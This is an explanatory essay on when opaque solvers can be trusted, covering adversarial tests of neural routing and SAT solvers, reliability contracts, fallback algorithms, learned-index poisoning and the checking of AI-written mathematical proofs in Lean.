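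A method that people understand completely can also be fragile. The nearest-neighbour rule for the travelling salesman problem can be stated in one sentence, yet an automated attacker worsened its tours more than it worsened those of the neural network MatNet.

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, defended black boxes in the same year. She argued that using one is reasonable when it outperforms the alternatives and people can tolerate its errors. Planning delivery routes fits this description, because a poor route wastes fuel but harms nobody.

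It is hard to know whether the errors are tolerable, because an average does not show how large they can get. POMO's routes were nearly optimal on ordinary maps of 100 cities but more than a third too long on maps altered to defeat it. The company could limit its losses by also running a simple heuristic and driving the shorter of the two routes. NeuroSAT's "unsatisfiable" answers come without proofs, so its users have no similar protection.

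### Reliable processes

Computational reliabilism, which the philosopher Juan Durán developed with co-authors, bases trust in a result on the process that produced it. If the process gives correct results most of the time, people are justified in believing its output even if they can't follow the steps. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results or from a history of successful use. Most people trust a thermometer for this kind of reason.

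However, any single result belongs to several classes, and a solver may be reliable in one class and unreliable in another. A forecast of 41 °C for tomorrow is a temperature forecast, a summer forecast and perhaps a forecast of record heat. GraphCast was generally more accurate than HRES on ordinary temperatures but missed far more heat records. Its track record doesn't settle which of these two findings should determine how much to trust tomorrow's forecast.

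### Shen's contracts

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, deals with this problem by making the user state the class in advance. He treats an AI system as a function that always returns the same output for the same input, once any random seed is included in the input. Such a function has no intentions, so trusting it can only mean expecting it to behave in a certain way. The user writes down the expected behaviour as a contract with three parts:

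- a distribution of inputs
- one or more tasks, each of which measures some property of the system's behaviour
- a rule that determines whether the measured performance counts as success

For a cyclone model, the inputs might be next season's storms, the task might be to measure the average track error five days ahead, and success might mean an error below 300 km. The system's trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

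P(the system fulfils the contract | B)

Here B is all the available evidence about the system's behaviour, which can include mathematical proofs and test results on unfamiliar inputs. Shen calls these items "behavior certificates". They describe the system as a whole, whereas a SAT solver's certificate supports a single answer.

If the user has many samples from the contract's distribution, they can estimate the probability directly by running the system on them. Otherwise, they have to infer it from the system's behaviour on other inputs. New samples of ordinary weather arrive every day, but there are no samples of a Category 5 cyclone in an ocean basin that has never had one.

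Shen concludes from this that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas being able to run the system at will is both. He argues that interpretability isn't necessary because doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients learn to trust a pacemaker by checking their pulse. He also warns that an explanation may be untrustworthy, and that a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

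Even when a user can run a system at will, testing is often too slow a way to gather evidence. By the rule of three, confirming a very low failure rate takes millions of tests. Once someone understands the mechanism, using that knowledge can take much less computation. Gross and colleagues proved that a network for finding the largest of four numbers is right on at least 95.31% of inputs. By their operation counts, this took about as much computation as running the network four times. Four successful random tests would show only that its accuracy is above 47%, with 95% confidence. Shen accepts that interpretability can save data in this way and that it helps when the contract is vague. His claim that interpretability isn't necessary still holds, but in practice a user may have no other way to get enough evidence about rare inputs.

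### Mapping where a solver works

A large test set can still leave out whole types of input. Instance space analysis, developed by the mathematician Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues, is a systematic way to look for such gaps. The researcher measures features of each test instance, such as the size and density of a graph, and runs several solvers on every instance. The features that best account for differences in performance determine where each instance goes on a two-dimensional map. The region where a solver performs well is called its footprint. If instances could exist in an empty part of the map, the researcher generates some and tests the solvers on them.

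The routing results show how a footprint can be more informative than an average. Suppose the two features are the number of cities and how clustered they are, and a solver performs well if its tours are less than 5% too long. The original POMO's footprint includes uniform maps of 100 and 200 cities but not clustered maps of 100. The footprint of the version trained on clustered maps includes both kinds of map at 100 cities but not uniform maps of 200. Neither footprint extends to 500 cities. A company that knows its own maps can use the footprints to choose between the two versions. A single average over all the maps would be less useful because it would mostly reflect how many of each kind were in the test set.

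The map is reliable only if its features capture the differences that affect a solver's performance. If no feature distinguishes a spiral of cities from an even spread, a spiral might land close to layouts that POMO solves well. The independent-set graphs that defeated every solver in *SailSearch* contained hidden systems of equations, which size and density would not reveal. Footprints also offer little protection from an opponent, since tiny changes like those that fooled NeuroSAT would barely move a formula on the map.

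### A predicted position with a guaranteed fallback

If testing can't show how often a solver fails, its user may still be able to limit the damage from a failure. In the field called "algorithms with predictions", researchers combine a hand-designed algorithm with a model's predictions, which may be wrong. They want the combination to perform close to the best possible when the prediction is good (consistency) and never much worse than a good ordinary algorithm, however bad the prediction is (robustness). Ideally, performance declines gradually as the prediction gets worse.

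Searching a sorted list is the standard example. Plain binary search takes at most 20 looks to find an item in a list of a million. Suppose a model predicts that the item is at position 400,000, but it is at 400,007. The search starts at the predicted position, finds that the item comes later, and looks 1, 2, 4 and 8 places past 400,000. Position 400,008 is too far, so the item must be at 400,005, 400,006 or 400,007. Binary search among these three takes at most two more looks, for a total of at most seven.

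In general, if the prediction is off by at most 2^k places, where k is at least 1, the search takes at most 2k + 1 looks. One is at the predicted position, k + 1 are at the doubling distances, and k − 1 are for the final binary search. This gives the following limits:

| Prediction off by at most | Looks needed at most |
|---|---|
| 8 places | 7 |
| 512 places | 19 |
| 1,024 places | 21 |
| 524,288 places, just over half the list | 39 |

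The prediction saves time if it is within about 500 places of the item. With a useless prediction, the search takes about twice as long as plain binary search but still finds the item. People can rely on these limits without knowing how the model works or even how often it is right.

Whether the model is worth using depends on how often it is right. If it is either within 8 places or off by about half the list, it has to be close at least 59% of the time to beat plain binary search, since 7 × 0.59 + 39 × 0.41 is about 20, the number of looks binary search needs. The designer can lower this figure by having the search abandon the prediction after looking 64 places away and start a plain binary search. By then it has used 8 looks and needs at most 20 more, so the worst case falls from about 40 looks to 28. The model now has to be close only about 38% of the time, but the search takes longer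 when the prediction is off by a few hundred places.

Other problems need more care, because following a slightly wrong prediction can make the result much worse. Suppose jobs arrive at random at a single server, and the aim is to minimise the average time until a job is finished. If the length of each job is known, the best rule is to run whichever job has the least work remaining. With only estimates, this rule can perform very badly, even if every estimate is within a fixed factor of the true length. A modified version avoids this problem. If every estimate is between b times and a times the true length, the modified rule's average time is at most a constant times a/b times the shortest average possible with known lengths. It approaches that shortest average as the estimates improve, and it doesn't need to know a or b in advance.

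A fallback can also protect correctness. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set of keys. It sometimes reports that an absent key is present, but never that a present key is absent. A neural network that predicts membership may take less space but can make both kinds of mistake. To restore the guarantee, the designer runs the network on every key in the set and stores the ones it misses in a small ordinary Bloom filter. The program reports a key as absent only if the network and the small filter both do.

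These methods work because the program can detect a wrong prediction or list the model's mistakes in advance. A weather forecaster cannot do either of these things before the weather arrives.

### Learned indexes when someone adds bad data

The learned index of Kraska and colleagues applies the same idea to databases, and it can be faster than conventional indexes on data that does not change. The model's errors only slow lookups, but anyone who can add data to the database can try to make those errors large.

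An attacker can make a very simple learned index inaccurate by adding a single key. For example, a table holds the keys 1 to 1,000 in order, and the index predicts a key's position from how far it lies between the smallest and largest keys. The predictions are perfect until the attacker adds the key 1,000,000. The key 500 now lies about 0.05% of the way from the smallest to the largest, so the index predicts a position near the start of the table instead of position 500. For key 1,000, the error is 998 places.

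How much the attack slows a lookup depends on the search that follows the prediction. Moving one place at a time from the prediction would take about 500 looks to find key 500. The doubling search takes at most 19, and plain binary search on the whole table takes at most 10. The attack doesn't affect binary search because the number of looks depends on how many keys there are, not on their values. Practical learned indexes use many small models instead of one straight line, so a single extreme key would usually do less harm. An attacker who adds keys in the right places can still increase the models' errors, because the models have to fit whatever the table contains.

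A database that accepts data from strangers needs a limit on the worst-case search time. The error limit that Kraska and colleagues record is not enough, because an attack may widen it to cover most of the table.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

If every answer is checked, nobody has to trust the solver. A large test of this approach in mathematics came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. An internal model that outsiders can't run had written most of the text. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was including Lean versions of "many of the proofs". *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that about 42% of the main results in the collection have a Lean version.

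OpenAI warned in its description of the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

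Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the faults.

Errors like this one can spread because the manuscripts build on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new results in the collection, both unconfirmed at the time of writing. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 86%.

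The number of problems a solver fails to solve also affects how far its apparent solutions can be trusted. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Suppose such a model correctly solves 300 of them and writes a convincing but faulty proof for 2% of the other 3,700. It then produces 374 apparent solutions, of which 74, or about one in five, are wrong. Nobody knows the real rate of faulty proofs, but this possibility is a reason for OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, as the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants. Infobae reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable and worries mainly about those without a Lean check.

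Human readers can't easily fill that gap. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If he had received it as a journal editor, he would have rejected it at once.

### When the Lean statement differs from the paper

A Lean check guarantees only the statement as written in Lean. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program is correct but requires only that its output be in order. Lean would accept a proof for a program that always returns an empty list, because the programmer left out the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input. Leaving out a condition makes a theorem easier to prove if the theorem claims that some object exists, but it makes a theorem about all objects of a certain kind stronger.

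One manuscript in OpenAI's collection requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that the Lean version omits this requirement, and OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission. For some other manuscripts, the Lean files prove only part of the claim. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) judged several of the collection's formal statements faithful, but it lists one group of manuscripts whose Lean files cover only companion results, not the main theorem. Anyone who wants to rely on a result therefore has to check what its Lean files prove.

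OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, which the company had released separately in September, had a similar mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it gives no support to the argument in the paper.

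Comparing a formal statement with the intended theorem is usually much less work than reading the proof. *LeanReviewBench* mentions a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool selected 14 of them for a person to compare with the intended mathematics. The Lean kernel can check the rest, though a person also has to check that the proof assumes no extra axioms.

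### Theorems that people can use before they understand them

The best-known result in OpenAI's collection concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript makes the weaker claim that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this claim is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues report that someone outside the company repeated the Lean check.

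Human experts have also "unpacked" this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques the work draws on, believed a companion manuscript with the weaker limit of 11/12 was correct. He and others were still reviewing it in late October.

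Experts confirmed a later OpenAI proof, on the equations of Yang–Mills theory in physics, before they understood it well. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists examined it. HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that the committee affirmed in November that the proof establishes the existence of the theory, but that its members admitted they lacked a deep understanding of the argument. They had used another OpenAI model, Astra, to help them understand the Lean code. Their account of how the proof works may therefore contain that model's mistakes, although these would not affect the Lean check.

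On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Within about a day, two organisations from the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

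Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis in other proofs, because that requires only that it be true. They had also hoped a proof would reveal new connections between areas of mathematics, which a certificate can't do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that they will spend the next few months working out how the proof works.
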